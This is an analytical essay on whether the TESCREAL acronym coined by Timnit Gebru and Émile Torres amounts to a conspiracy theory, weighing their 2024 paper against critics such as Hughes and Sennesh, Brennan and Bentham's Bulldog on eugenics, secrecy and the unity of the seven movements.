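# Is TESCREAL a conspiracy theory? The objection and the replies

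## What Gebru and Torres claim

TESCREAL is an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it in 2023. They regard the seven movements as one "bundle" of overlapping ideologies behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Critics object that the acronym ties loosely connected groups to a single sinister agenda, and some call it a conspiracy theory.

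Gebru works on algorithmic bias, co-founded the organisation Black in AI and runs the research institute DAIR. Google fired her in 2020, by her account over concerns she had raised about large language models. Torres writes on the history and ethics of human extinction and used to be a longtermist. Torres told Hendrix (2024), on the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they had spent ten years in the movement they now criticise, much of it on AI safety. At Truthdig's July 2023 live event, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said they left because they had begun to read scholars who were not white men, had come to find the philosophical arguments for longtermism weak, and had studied utopian movements that turned violent.

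By Torres's account, Torres and Gebru coined the acronym as shorthand while drafting a paper on the ideas that had shaped AI. Nearly every influential person in the paper needed several labels. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a technological singularity, worked closely with the leading modern cosmist, had strong ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Spelling this out for each person became unmanageable. Gebru had joined the project with a narrower interest in how eugenics had influenced the AGI movement, and she told the Truthdig audience that she was surprised to find the connection so direct.

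### The seven movements

The letters in TESCREAL roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared. Most of the dates here come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which is keyed to the sections of Gebru and Torres's paper.

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically, to the point of becoming "posthuman". The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957. The organised movement dates from the late 1980s, and Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.
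- Extropianism was the first organised form of modern transhumanism, and a libertarian one. Max More and Tom Morrow started it around 1988. Its central idea, "extropy", is an imagined opposite of entropy: intelligence, order and vitality that grow without limit.
- Singularitarianism adds an expected turning point, at which an AI becomes able to improve itself, gets better at doing so with each round, and soon far exceeds human beings. The word dates from 1991. Its best-known figures are Ray Kurzweil, who published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000.
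- Cosmism, in the modern form that Gebru and Torres mean, looks forward to posthumans and sentient AIs that spread through space and re-engineer the universe. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel set it out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). An older Russian cosmism goes back to the late nineteenth century.
- Rationalism here means the community around the website LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and not the philosophical school of the same name. Its members try to reason better by studying probability and cognitive bias, and many of them concluded that AI was the most important thing to work on.
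- Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord gave it an organisation in Oxford in 2011, the Centre for Effective Altruism, with global poverty as the first focus.
- Longtermism counts effects on the far future among the most important considerations in ethics. Its main figures are Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and the word dates from 2017.

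The dispute is over what connects the seven ideologies, and at least the definition of transhumanism is not at issue. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's essay against the acronym, describes transhumanism in much the same way as Gebru and Torres do.

Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top, because longtermism combines the themes of the others into a single view of what the future ought to be. The step from effective altruism to longtermism is arithmetic. About 1.3 billion people now live in what economists call multidimensional poverty, while Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 future people, most of them digital. If an action raises the chance of that future by one part in 10^48, its expected gain is 10^10 people, or ten billion, which is several times the number now in poverty. Anyone who wants to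 help as many people as possible, and who accepts both the estimate and this way of counting, will put the far future first. Strong longtermism, which Greaves and MacAskill defended in 2019, holds this view. The looser definition above does not require it, but Torres often has the strong version in mind when describing the movement as a whole.

### Four grounds for one bundle

In their paper and in talks about it, Gebru and Torres give four main grounds for grouping the movements.

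One is descent from eugenics, the project of improving the human stock by controlling heredity. Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The authors' case goes beyond ancestry, since they also hold that eugenic worries survived into the later movements. Globaia reports one of their examples: in an influential paper of 2002, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will outbreed the more intelligent, among the existential risks, in the same catalogue as nuclear war. (Whether the eugenics link is fair is itself in dispute.)

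The communities also overlap. Yudkowsky was an active Extropian in the 1990s, then founded the main singularitarian institute and later LessWrong, so his career spans three of the seven movements. Gebru made the same point about the present, telling the Truthdig audience that "they all go to the same conferences". If she is right, a critic who treats the seven as separate will keep encountering the same people, though these examples don't show how much the movements overlap as a whole.

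Gebru and Torres also claim that the TESCREAL ideologies share techno-utopian aims: to become posthuman, live indefinitely, colonise space and fill it with enormous numbers of happy people. The best example is in Bostrom's first paper on existential risk. According to Torres, it defined the term by reference to transhumanism, so that a failure ever to become posthuman could count as an existential catastrophe. On that reading, the central concept of longtermism already contains the goal of transhumanism, and the two movements share ideas as well as people.

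The last ground is influence on AI, and the usual example is DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. Hassabis got funding from the investor Peter Thiel after that year's Singularity Summit, a singularitarian conference. Torres argues that Hassabis and Legg had long been involved in these circles and started the company because they had absorbed the idea that superintelligence would be the pivotal event in human history.

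The word "TESCREAL" was in use before Gebru and Torres's paper came out in 2024. Until then, most people who argued over the idea had social media posts, talks and magazine essays to go by. In June 2023 Torres reported, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that the *Financial Times*, Business Insider and VentureBeat had all used or investigated the word. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Few others have described themselves this way, but Gebru and Torres apply the word to anyone who, in their judgment, endorses any or all of the seven ideologies.

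### The argument of the paper

The full statement, "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in AI that were having trouble getting published elsewhere, and that the contributors helped review one another's work.

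Gebru and Torres start from an engineering problem. Engineers test a system against the job it has to do, but AGI has no specific job, and its builders do not agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin, in the first book on AGI (2007), described a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly safety-test a system meant to do anything. They then ask why so many people in AI treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal.

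*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists three kinds of evidence that Gebru and Torres drew on: the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and scholarly histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They use this evidence to trace the TESCREAL ideologies back to eugenics. First-wave eugenicists, from Francis Galton in the nineteenth century onwards, wanted to change the population over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. A second wave arose with genetic engineering, which promised improvements within a single generation and, according to its supporters, by individual choice. Gebru and Torres count modern transhumanism as part of this second wave, and the rest of the bundle as its offshoots. They see AGI, a being more intelligent than any human, as the next step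 in the same project. Goertzel said outright that he wanted a "transhuman AGI".

Gebru and Torres link these ideas to AI companies through funding. OpenAI came after DeepMind. Elon Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others launched it in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy, the main effective-altruist funder, later granted it $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor in effective altruism.

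An obvious difficulty is that many people in these movements fear AGI. Gebru and Torres answer that utopia and apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". If a well-designed AGI would solve every problem and a badly designed one would kill everyone, then both hope and fear give careful builders a reason to build it first. Torres says that doomers, who dread advanced AI, and accelerationists, who want it as fast as possible, disagree mainly about the odds of disaster and hardly at all about the future they want. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, adopts this part of the argument and claims that the threat of apocalypse has spurred members of the bundle to build AGI, despite occasional calls to stop.

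The harms that Gebru and Torres attribute to the race fall on people alive now. Jaiswal groups them under four heads:

- Companies release systems without a defined purpose, which are unsafe for that reason. Meta advertised its model Galactica in 2022 as a tool for summarising papers, solving mathematics problems and more, and withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.
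- The systems consume vast resources, with environmental costs that land mostly on marginalised groups, and their training data grow too large for anyone to document or check.
- Talk of machines that think lets companies evade responsibility for how they build them. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters.
- The language of safety lets the same companies present themselves as humanity's guardians while they centralise power.

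Gebru and Torres see old prejudices behind all four. They write in their abstract that the racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism of the eugenicists "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". Their comparatively modest remedy is for researchers to give up on an all-knowing system and work on defined tasks, such as detecting a crop disease or translating a particular language, for which they can develop safety protocols.

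The paper thus argues for narrow, testable systems and uses the history of eugenics and transhumanism to explain why people pursue a system with no specified job instead. The first argument doesn't depend on the second. Even if all of that history were irrelevant to AI, a system with no specified job would still be hard to test, and the Kenyan workers would still have been paid what they were. The charge of conspiracy theory applies to the historical explanation and leaves the case for narrow, testable systems largely unaffected.

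### How the paper qualifies its claim

Gebru and Torres say that many people in AI do not hold the TESCREAL ideologies. In a sentence Jaiswal quotes, they write that "TESCREAList ideologies drive the AGI race", but also that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". Jaiswal reports that they also acknowledge people who work on AGI and may not see how close they are to such views. Torres told Hendrix that one of the paper's "explicit claims" is that many employees of the AI companies do not accept the TESCREAL visions and that others are "just unaware of their proximity to them". Torres also mentioned contacts at DeepMind who work on specific problems and are critical of the whole outlook.

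Globaia adds that even people associated with the seven movements do not all believe everything in the description. This caveat is more relevant to an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities than any point about DeepMind's staff. But the wording is Globaia's own, from a note on its simplified definitions, so it deserves less weight than the sentence Jaiswal quotes.

Given these concessions, the claim is about the people who founded and funded the companies and set their goals. A founder who wanted AGI for reasons unrelated to the bundle would be a counterexample, but an engineer who has never heard of cosmism is not. The claim is still causal, because it uses the verb "drive".

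Torres gives the ideologies more influence in some accounts than in others. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is half of the picture or perhaps less, and that without the ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now", but could not remember whether that claim was in the paper. In *TESCREAL*, a later entry for an Oxford encyclopedia, Torres describes a single "movement" that dates back to the early 1990s, and an AGI race that emerged "to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". Neither the abstract of that entry nor that of the 2024 paper mentions the people in AI who reject this vision or have never noticed it.

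## Does the framing allege a hidden plot?

The best-known version of the conspiracy charge came from the left, in James Hughes and Eli Sennesh's June 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he and Bostrom founded in 2004. He has long argued that the state should make enhancement technologies available to everyone. Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. They write as left-wing futurists, not effective altruists. One effective altruist who recommended the essay to others in the movement thought it too harsh on EA and longtermism.

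Hughes and Sennesh say the TESCREAL framing depicts a "cabal of Silicon Valley elites" promoting a toxic bundle of ideas through a global network of companies, universities and nonprofits. In their account, Gebru and Torres try to "connect the dots" between the people who hold these ideas and eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. Hughes and Sennesh object that conspiracy analysis of this kind "is always a misleading way to understand the world". They don't defend the elites, and they share some of the criticism of the ideologies. But they say that each of the seven has a progressive wing that the acronym ignores, and that the philosophies contain mutually exclusive tenets. For example, the Extropians wanted free markets to steer the future, while Hughes wants public provision. People with incompatible aims would find it hard to conspire together, though this counts more against the unity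 of the bundle than against any secrecy in it.

The essay came out ten months before the *First Monday* paper, so Hughes and Sennesh were answering posts, talks and magazine articles. "Cabal" is also their word, and they do not present it as a quotation. Two years later, both were guests on *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), a Bungacast podcast episode released to subscribers in July and to everyone that November. The programme notes link to the 2023 essay, and their first question is "What is wrong with the acronym TESCREAL?" This is good evidence that Hughes and Sennesh still reject the acronym, but weaker evidence that they would still call it a conspiracy theory.

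### The paper against a definition

Many philosophers who study conspiracy theories define them neutrally. Duetz and Dentith (2022), in *Reconciling Conceptual Confusions in the Le Monde Debate on Conspiracy Theories*, describe conspiracies as "plots committed by multiple people to further their own interests by deceiving others". A conspiracy theory is an explanation of an event that cites such a plot as a salient cause. Some such theories are true. Tobacco companies conspired to hide the dangers of smoking, and members of al-Qaeda conspired to carry out the attacks of 11 September 2001. Duetz and Dentith conclude that each theory must be judged on its evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that conspiracy analysis always misleads.

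Other researchers also specify that the plotters are powerful. *The Conspiracy Money Machine* (2023), a study of conspiracy channels on the messaging service Telegram, uses what it calls the most common definition: a belief that an event results from a secret plan by powerful people or organisations. Together, the two definitions require a group, a joint plan, secrecy or deception, and an event that the plan explains.

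Gebru and Torres do name a group, the founders, funders and theorists whose careers span several of the seven movements. Some of them also worked near each other. Torres said at the Truthdig event that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had shared office space with the Centre for Effective Altruism for many years.

They also offer an explanation for the race to build AGI. Torres wrote in Truthdig in June 2023 that "little that's going on right now with AI makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework". This attempt to explain a whole industry with one framework is the feature of the framing that most resembles a conspiracy theory. But an explanation can be too ambitious without involving a plot. Historians often explain the spread of free-market policies in the 1980s by pointing to economists, think tanks and donors who shared a doctrine. They may be right or wrong, but they aren't alleging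 a conspiracy.

There is much less evidence for a joint plan. Neither the paper's abstract nor the summaries by Jaiswal and Globaia describe a meeting or agreement in which the founders jointly decided to pursue AGI. People came to want the same thing through persuasion, as they read the same authors, went to the same conferences and took money from the same investors. The companies are also rivals, and the doomers and accelerationists publicly campaign against each other over whether to build AGI at all. Torres's later entry for the Oxford encyclopedia comes closer to alleging a plan, because it describes the race as emerging from a single "movement", which, unlike a set of ideas, can organise and pursue a strategy.

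Brennan lists the activities Torres has objected to: taking part in governments, foreign-policy circles and the UN, raising money, advising people on how to talk to journalists, winning over good communicators, and avoiding needless controversy. Brennan replies that all social movements do these things, and that "it isn't a dark conspiracy for a movement to try to achieve its goals". This seems right as an answer to the charge of plotting. Advice on handling journalists, for example, would be evidence of a conspiracy only if it were meant to hide what the movement was doing. But the reply doesn't show that the lobbying is harmless, since a movement can pursue a bad policy by ordinary means.

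The paper most clearly fails to meet the condition of secrecy. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she found the link between AGI and eugenics by reading the first book on AGI and then Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, both of which anyone can buy. Most of the paper's other known sources are also public, such as OpenAI's charter, Bostrom's articles and news reports on funding. In *What Is TESCREALism?*, Morris accepts the framing and even calls the movement a cult, but describes Google's dismissal of Gebru as ideological discipline "operating in broad daylight".

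A few details point towards concealment. Globaia reports that Gebru and Torres cite messages from an Extropian mailing list in 1996, in which members worried that the media would brand transhumanists as neo-eugenicists, racists or neo-Nazis. They also cite an internal scoring system at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which a former effective altruist, Carla Cremer, made public. The strongest example is in the paper's main thesis. In the summary on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, she and Torres write that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". If they mean that companies profess concern for safety to escape scrutiny, they are alleging deceit. They would be alleging a conspiracy only if they also meant that the companies had agreed to do this together, and each company has its own reasons to present itself well.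 Critics of oil companies make much the same accusation about green advertising.

No direct reply from Torres or Gebru to the word "conspiracy" has turned up, although Torres has written so much on the subject that one may exist. When effective altruists discussed Hughes and Sennesh's essay online, one commenter said that it used the accusation in bad faith. The commenter agreed that including cosmism was a stretch, but thought most of the other movements obviously overlapped, because nearly all the labels fit Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The commenter argued that putting people in a loose and unflattering category is ordinary political point-scoring, not conspiracy theorising. Brennan uses the same argument to defend effective altruism, whereas the commenter uses it to defend the movement's critics, and it concedes that Gebru and Torres may have exaggerated or been unfair.

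### Writers who went further

Some people who adopted the acronym made larger claims with it. In *Understanding TESCREAL* (2023), an article for the *Washington Spectator*, Dave Troy connects the bundle to Eurasianism, a Russian doctrine that casts Russia as the centre of a civilisation opposed to the West. He takes the C to stand for the older Russian cosmism, which the scholar Marlène Laruelle treats as fundamental to Russian nationalism. The cosmist Vladimir Vernadsky developed the idea of a "noosphere", a kind of global brain, which influenced Vladimir Putin's chief of staff, Anton Vaino. Another cosmist, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, worked out formulae for rocketry and influenced Musk. Troy describes longtermism as a mix of cosmism and effective altruism. He admits that such a bundle "might seem to be dangerously reductive", but finds it hard not to see the ideologies as "integral to the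 Eurasianist worldview", and urges readers to consider their "alignment with Eurasianism and Putin's agenda".

This argument goes wrong at the start, because Gebru and Torres mean Goertzel's modern cosmism, not Russian cosmism. Without the Russian cosmists, little connects effective altruism to the Kremlin. Admiring a rocket pioneer also does not mean sharing the politics of everyone else who admired him.

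In *Against TESCREALISM*, Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, checked Troy's conclusion against what effective altruists say and do. The blogger knew of no effective altruist, Rationalist or transhumanist who supported Putin. When effective altruists discussed Putin on their forum, they worried that the invasion of Ukraine had made the end of the world more likely. The blogger also put the share of effective altruists on the left or centre-left at 72 per cent, and pointed out that Bankman-Fried, one of Troy's examples of a rightward turn, had donated millions of dollars to Democratic politicians. Troy writes of "alignment" and does not say that Moscow directs anyone. But Troy strings together influences until they reach a hostile government, and Hughes and Sennesh's complaint about connecting the dots describes this method well.

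Neşe Devenot, who studies psychedelics, uses the term in a way that is closer to the original. "TESCREAL hallucinations: Psychedelic and AI hype as inequality engines" (2023) examines media interviews, blog posts, podcasts and press releases. Devenot argues that "global tech elites" are using both psychedelics and AI for their own ends, and that TESCREALism is "a driving force in major segments of the psychedelic pharmaceutical industry". The evidence is public, as it is in Gebru and Torres's paper, but the claim goes further because it gives the elites a common purpose across two industries. Interviews and press releases can show that executives talk in similar utopian terms, but a company that hopes to sell a new drug has a commercial reason to talk that way whether or not it shares a larger project with anyone.

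### Eugenics and the dots

Hughes and Sennesh's phrase about connecting the dots applies above all to eugenics. Gebru and Torres's paper, as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, claims that the ideologies "have a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics". Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist*, a hostile article about Gebru, calls this a "tenuous series of philosophical evolutions" and reduces it to a syllogism in which all utopian thinking today has its roots in eugenics, everyone working on AGI wants utopia, and so they are all eugenicists. Gebru and Torres do not argue this, and they say that not everyone associated with building AGI holds these worldviews. But the caricature does show that the step from an idea's roots to what people now believe needs support. The politics writer Danyl McLauchlan says at Radio New Zealand that effective altruists, who generally want to help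 the poor, were astounded to be lumped into a eugenics conspiracy.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives the fullest version of the objection. The blogger imagines an opponent of democracy who invents a category called "Demotism", meaning any ideology of rule by the people, puts fascism and communism in it along with democracy, and then points to the millions whom Demotism has killed. This method can discredit anything by grouping it with bad things, joined by "the loose threads that might comprise a conspiracy board". The blogger says the argument from eugenics also commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by its origin instead of its merits. Effective altruism goes back to Singer, MacAskill and Ord, none of whom the blogger considers a eugenicist. If Huxley's eugenics makes transhumanism eugenicist, along with any movement that mixes with transhumanists, then a man whose great-great-grandfather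 was a eugenicist is one too. The blogger adds that the political philosopher John Rawls also supported a form of eugenics, and nobody rejects his theory of justice for that reason.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same kind of genealogy to the critics. It traces Gebru and Torres's rhetoric about millenarianism to twentieth-century theological arguments over determinism and the Christian doctrine of postmillennialism. If correct, this history helps explain where their language came from, but it has no bearing on whether AGI companies are dangerous.

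The genetic fallacy objection succeeds against any argument that rejects an idea because of its origins. Nothing Huxley believed weakens the case for donating to a malaria charity. The objection has less force against the historical part of Gebru and Torres's argument, because why people came to want AGI is a question about origins. To rebut that part, a critic has to show that the earlier ideas did not lead people to want AGI, or that their influence was unimportant. The objection does not apply at all to Gebru and Torres's claims about what people in these movements believe now.

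Some of those claims are about voluntary genetic enhancement, and the evidence for them is public. Torres told the Truthdig audience that transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of eugenics, the voluntary kind known as liberal eugenics, though Torres thinks such a programme would restrict freedom in practice. Support for liberal eugenics is easy to find. A reader commenting under Bentham's Bulldog's own essay asks what is wrong with "positive, voluntaryist eugenics anyway". The commenter who accused Hughes and Sennesh of bad faith cited a post defending liberal eugenics that effective altruists had upvoted on their own forum.

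The same commenter cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), remembering a whole chapter on selective breeding, but others checked and found only a paragraph. The chapter surveys five possible routes to superintelligence, including artificial intelligence and whole brain emulation. One section covers biological enhancement, and one paragraph of that section covers selective breeding. In it Bostrom writes that a large-scale eugenics programme would face "major political and moral hurdles" and that better genetic technology would overtake it long before it produced results. He then turns to faster methods. The chapter discusses what might work and doesn't establish what Bostrom thinks people ought to do.

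Some people in these circles openly support voluntary enhancement, though a reader's comment and a popular post are not enough to show how many. Supporting it is different from supporting coercion or racial hierarchy. Someone who would let parents select embryos for health or intelligence may find the sterilisation laws of the 1920s abhorrent. The word "eugenics" covers both positions, and much of the quarrel comes from one side hearing the second when the other means the first. Torres adds to the confusion by citing *Should the Baby Live?*, a 1980s book in which Singer defended infanticide for some disabled newborns. Disabled people have good reason to object to that argument, but it concerns particular infants and their families, not the heredity of a population.

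The most serious claim is that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of the early eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Globaia lists some of the evidence. In the 1996 Extropian messages, leading figures ranked races by "intelligence". Prominent Rationalists have cited Charles Murray, a writer on race and IQ, with approval. The PELTIV scoring system, which Cremer disclosed, awarded points only for an IQ above 120 and subtracted points for an IQ of 100. It gave low scores to people who worked on poverty or climate change and the highest to those who worked on AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism only tested the system, and ranking people by IQ need not involve any view about heredity, but the system does support the charge that the movement is preoccupied with intelligence.

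Torres told the Truthdig audience that their first article in the series catalogued "some of the more egregious and shocking instances", and that once you start looking for discriminatory attitudes in this community "they sort of pop up everywhere". A search for shocking examples will find them in any movement with thousands of members and decades of archived messages, so it can't show how common the attitudes are. Showing that they are widespread would require surveying the members or taking a fair sample of what they write, and comparing the result with other groups of similar age, class and education.

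## Are the seven movements one thing?

If the seven movements have too little in common to share a name, the term TESCREAL is misleading whether or not it alleges a conspiracy. This is the main complaint of Brennan, who belongs to the Rationalist and effective-altruist circles of the San Francisco Bay Area and published the essay against the acronym in June 2024.

Brennan grants that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky believes that nobody yet knows how to build an AGI that won't wipe out humanity, and wants to pause the research indefinitely. Andreessen believes that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that people who delay it are responsible for deaths among the sick and starving. Yet in Brennan's account, both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will get very strange very quickly, that AI is among the technologies that will decide its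 course, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars.

Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. Republicans and Democrats seem to agree on very little, but the peasant would notice that both expect citizens to elect their leaders, to be free to criticise them, and to live under the same laws. The peasant needs a name for these shared assumptions, "liberal democracy", to make sense of the quarrel. TESCREAL can similarly help an outsider in Silicon Valley, where people who mostly talk to each other have stopped noticing their own assumptions.

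Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI and reject transhumanism and Extropianism. Similarly, knowing that an American believes in liberal democracy doesn't tell you what they think about taxes. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar complaint about the aims Torres attributes to the whole group, which range from maximising economic productivity to creating digital consciousness. The blogger had never heard anyone in the group name maximising economic productivity as a goal, and says that not all of them want to create digital consciousness.

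The analogy supports Torres more than Brennan may have intended. Voting is a procedure that people with different goals can use, whereas spreading across the stars is itself a goal. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen both want it, they share that goal as well as the terms of an argument.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven conference centre in Berkeley, put the objection more bluntly in *The Deep Lore of LightHaven, with Oliver Habryka (TBC episode)*, a podcast from December 2024. He said "I've never in my life met a cosmist", and added that apparently he was great friends with them. Few people are better placed to meet one, so his remark is fair evidence that hardly anyone in these circles calls themselves a cosmist, but it is weaker evidence about whether they hold cosmist ideas. Torres considers modern cosmism nearly identical to longtermism, except that longtermism is more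 explicitly based on utilitarian ethics, and Brennan calls it a near-synonym of Extropianism. If they are right, Habryka knows plenty of people with cosmist views, and the C in the acronym stands for Goertzel and his manifesto more than for a separate community.

### Torres's replies

Torres first answered in a list of frequently asked questions about the acronym, published at about the same time as Brennan's essay. There Torres denied ever having claimed that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a TESCREAList, and excluded effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had followed Torres's work for some time, thought that Brennan had described the earlier writing accurately and that Torres was now trying to distinguish between the movements. The new usage is narrower than the old one, which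 covered anyone who seemed to endorse any of the seven.

In a later essay for people sceptical of the acronym, Torres distinguishes it from the word "TESCREAList". The acronym names the ideologies from which the present outlook of Silicon Valley grew, and it includes effective altruism mainly because longtermism came out of it. "TESCREAList" describes what a person believes. Torres says a necessary condition for being one is a posthuman eschatology, the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species. These might be AI systems that replace us or radically transformed versions of ourselves. Torres adds that Gebru may see this differently.

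The essay then describes an imaginary map of ideologies, six feet by four, hanging on a wall. Up close, the seven movements occupy distinct places, with a good deal of overlap. From across the room they merge into one spot, while Gebru and Torres's position is more than five feet away from it on the map. Torres attributes the protests of people inside the cluster to the "narcissism of small differences", Freud's phrase for hostility between very similar groups.

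Gebru has said less about what unites the seven. On the website of her institute, DAIR, she and Torres write of a single "normative framework" that motivates much of the pursuit of AGI. She has also described the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists as one secular religion selling both utopia and apocalypse. At the Truthdig event, her evidence was that the same people go to the same conferences. An effective altruist who attends those conferences but gives only to malaria charities belongs to the community Gebru described but fails Torres's test.

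### What the new definition changes

Under this condition, someone who fears AI but doesn't want to create posthumans, as in Brennan's example, is not a TESCREAList. Torres therefore no longer attributes a belief to them that they don't hold.

But the answer also changes the claim. Suppose someone says that cyclists are environmentalists and, on meeting cyclists who are not, replies that only environmentalists count as cyclists. No counterexample can now refute the claim, but we also learn nothing from it about people who ride bicycles. Torres writes that all TESCREALists have more or less the same vision of the future, a posthuman paradise that superintelligence will bring about. If belief in a posthuman future defines a TESCREAList, then part of that claim is true by definition and can't be a discovery about what TESCREALists believe.

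Evidence could still refute some claims, including the claim that most people in the seven movements meet the condition, and the claim that those who do got the belief from these movements and not from, say, science fiction. Torres also claims that such people founded and lead the AI companies. These claims are worth making, and the third may well be largely true, but each needs its own support.

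For the first, Torres offers a chain of likelihoods. A transhumanist in Silicon Valley probably believes in the Singularity, someone who believes in the Singularity probably accepts a cosmist or longtermist picture of digital beings filling the universe, and someone who accepts that picture probably thinks we should use superintelligence to bring it about. Each step loses some people. If "probably" means four times in five, only about half of these transhumanists (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent) accept all three views. That is a lot of people, but it is also compatible with Brennan's complaint that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these ideas as holding all the rest.

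Another weakness of the map is that the distances on it depend on the choice of axes. The seven movements sit close together if one axis is the attitude to posthumanity, but they spread out if the axes are whether governments should stop AI research and whether markets or the state should provide enhancement. Torres chose the first kind of map, which is reasonable for someone who thinks the creation of posthumans is the most important thing at stake. But someone who wants to know how an effective altruist votes or donates needs a different map.

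The appeal to narcissism can't show that the differences are small. It explains why similar people might quarrel, so it applies only if there is other evidence that they are similar. If a Rationalist's agreement with Torres counts as evidence of closeness and disagreement counts as narcissism, no answer could count against the theory. Brennan does concede part of the point, however. They said in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) that what Lutherans hate most "is a different kind of Lutheran", and that many Rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen because their views are so similar to his in many ways.

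One reader of Torres's essay asked why Torres doesn't call these people posthumanists, if the posthuman future is what matters. Torres replied that academics already use the word for something quite different, and that others have described Torres as a "critical posthumanist". The reader then suggested "technological posthumanism". That name would describe the shared belief without making a claim about its history. The acronym combines the two, so anyone who accepts the belief seems to be associated with all seven movements, including some they may never have heard of.

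### Yudkowsky and the accelerationists

The hardest test of the bundle's unity is whether it can hold both doomers and accelerationists. Torres's essay compares Yudkowsky with Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos" and is a leading voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The movement champions fast, unregulated AI development and began partly to mock effective altruism's caution. It has no letter in the acronym, but Religion News Service reports that Torres counts it in the bundle. In Torres's view, e/accs think society is ready for superintelligence and many effective altruists think it isn't yet, but the two groups have the same ultimate goal. The bundle therefore includes an eighth movement and excludes some effective altruists, which confirms that membership now depends on the belief rather than the acronym.

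The table gives the two men's positions as Torres describes them.

| | Yudkowsky | Verdon |
|---|---|---|
| When to build superintelligence | Once researchers know how to give it human values; halt the work until then | As soon as possible |
| Whose values it should have | Ours | Any, provided that it is conscious |
| What happens to people alive now | They can become digital posthumans | It may replace them |
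| The long-term goal | A posthuman civilisation across many galaxies, powered by swarms of collectors around the stars | The same |

Torres finds only one significant difference here, the question of whose values the superintelligence should have, and otherwise calls the two worldviews "identical twins".

For Yudkowsky, everything else in the table follows from that one difference. He thinks a superintelligence without human values would kill everyone and fill the universe with things nobody cares about, so he can't regard Verdon's plan as a faster route to the future he wants. He is also asking governments for a treaty to stop the research, while Verdon wants as little regulation as possible.

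Torres replies that neither future has a place for ordinary human beings. Torres told Religion News Service that even in the best outcome of the AGI race, our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Torres calls both men pro-extinctionist and says that Yudkowsky has expressed no worry about posthumans replacing humanity as long as they are better. Brennan rejects the label and describes Yudkowsky as "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met".

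Much of this disagreement is about personal identity. Suppose that a computer runs a mind with all your memories, preferences and personality. If that mind is you, Yudkowsky hopes that everyone alive will survive. If it is a copy, he hopes that copies will replace everyone. The two sides could therefore agree about what Yudkowsky has written and still disagree about whether he wants humanity to end. Brennan accepts that Torres may regard the mind as a copy, but objects to Torres's contempt for people who think it is you.

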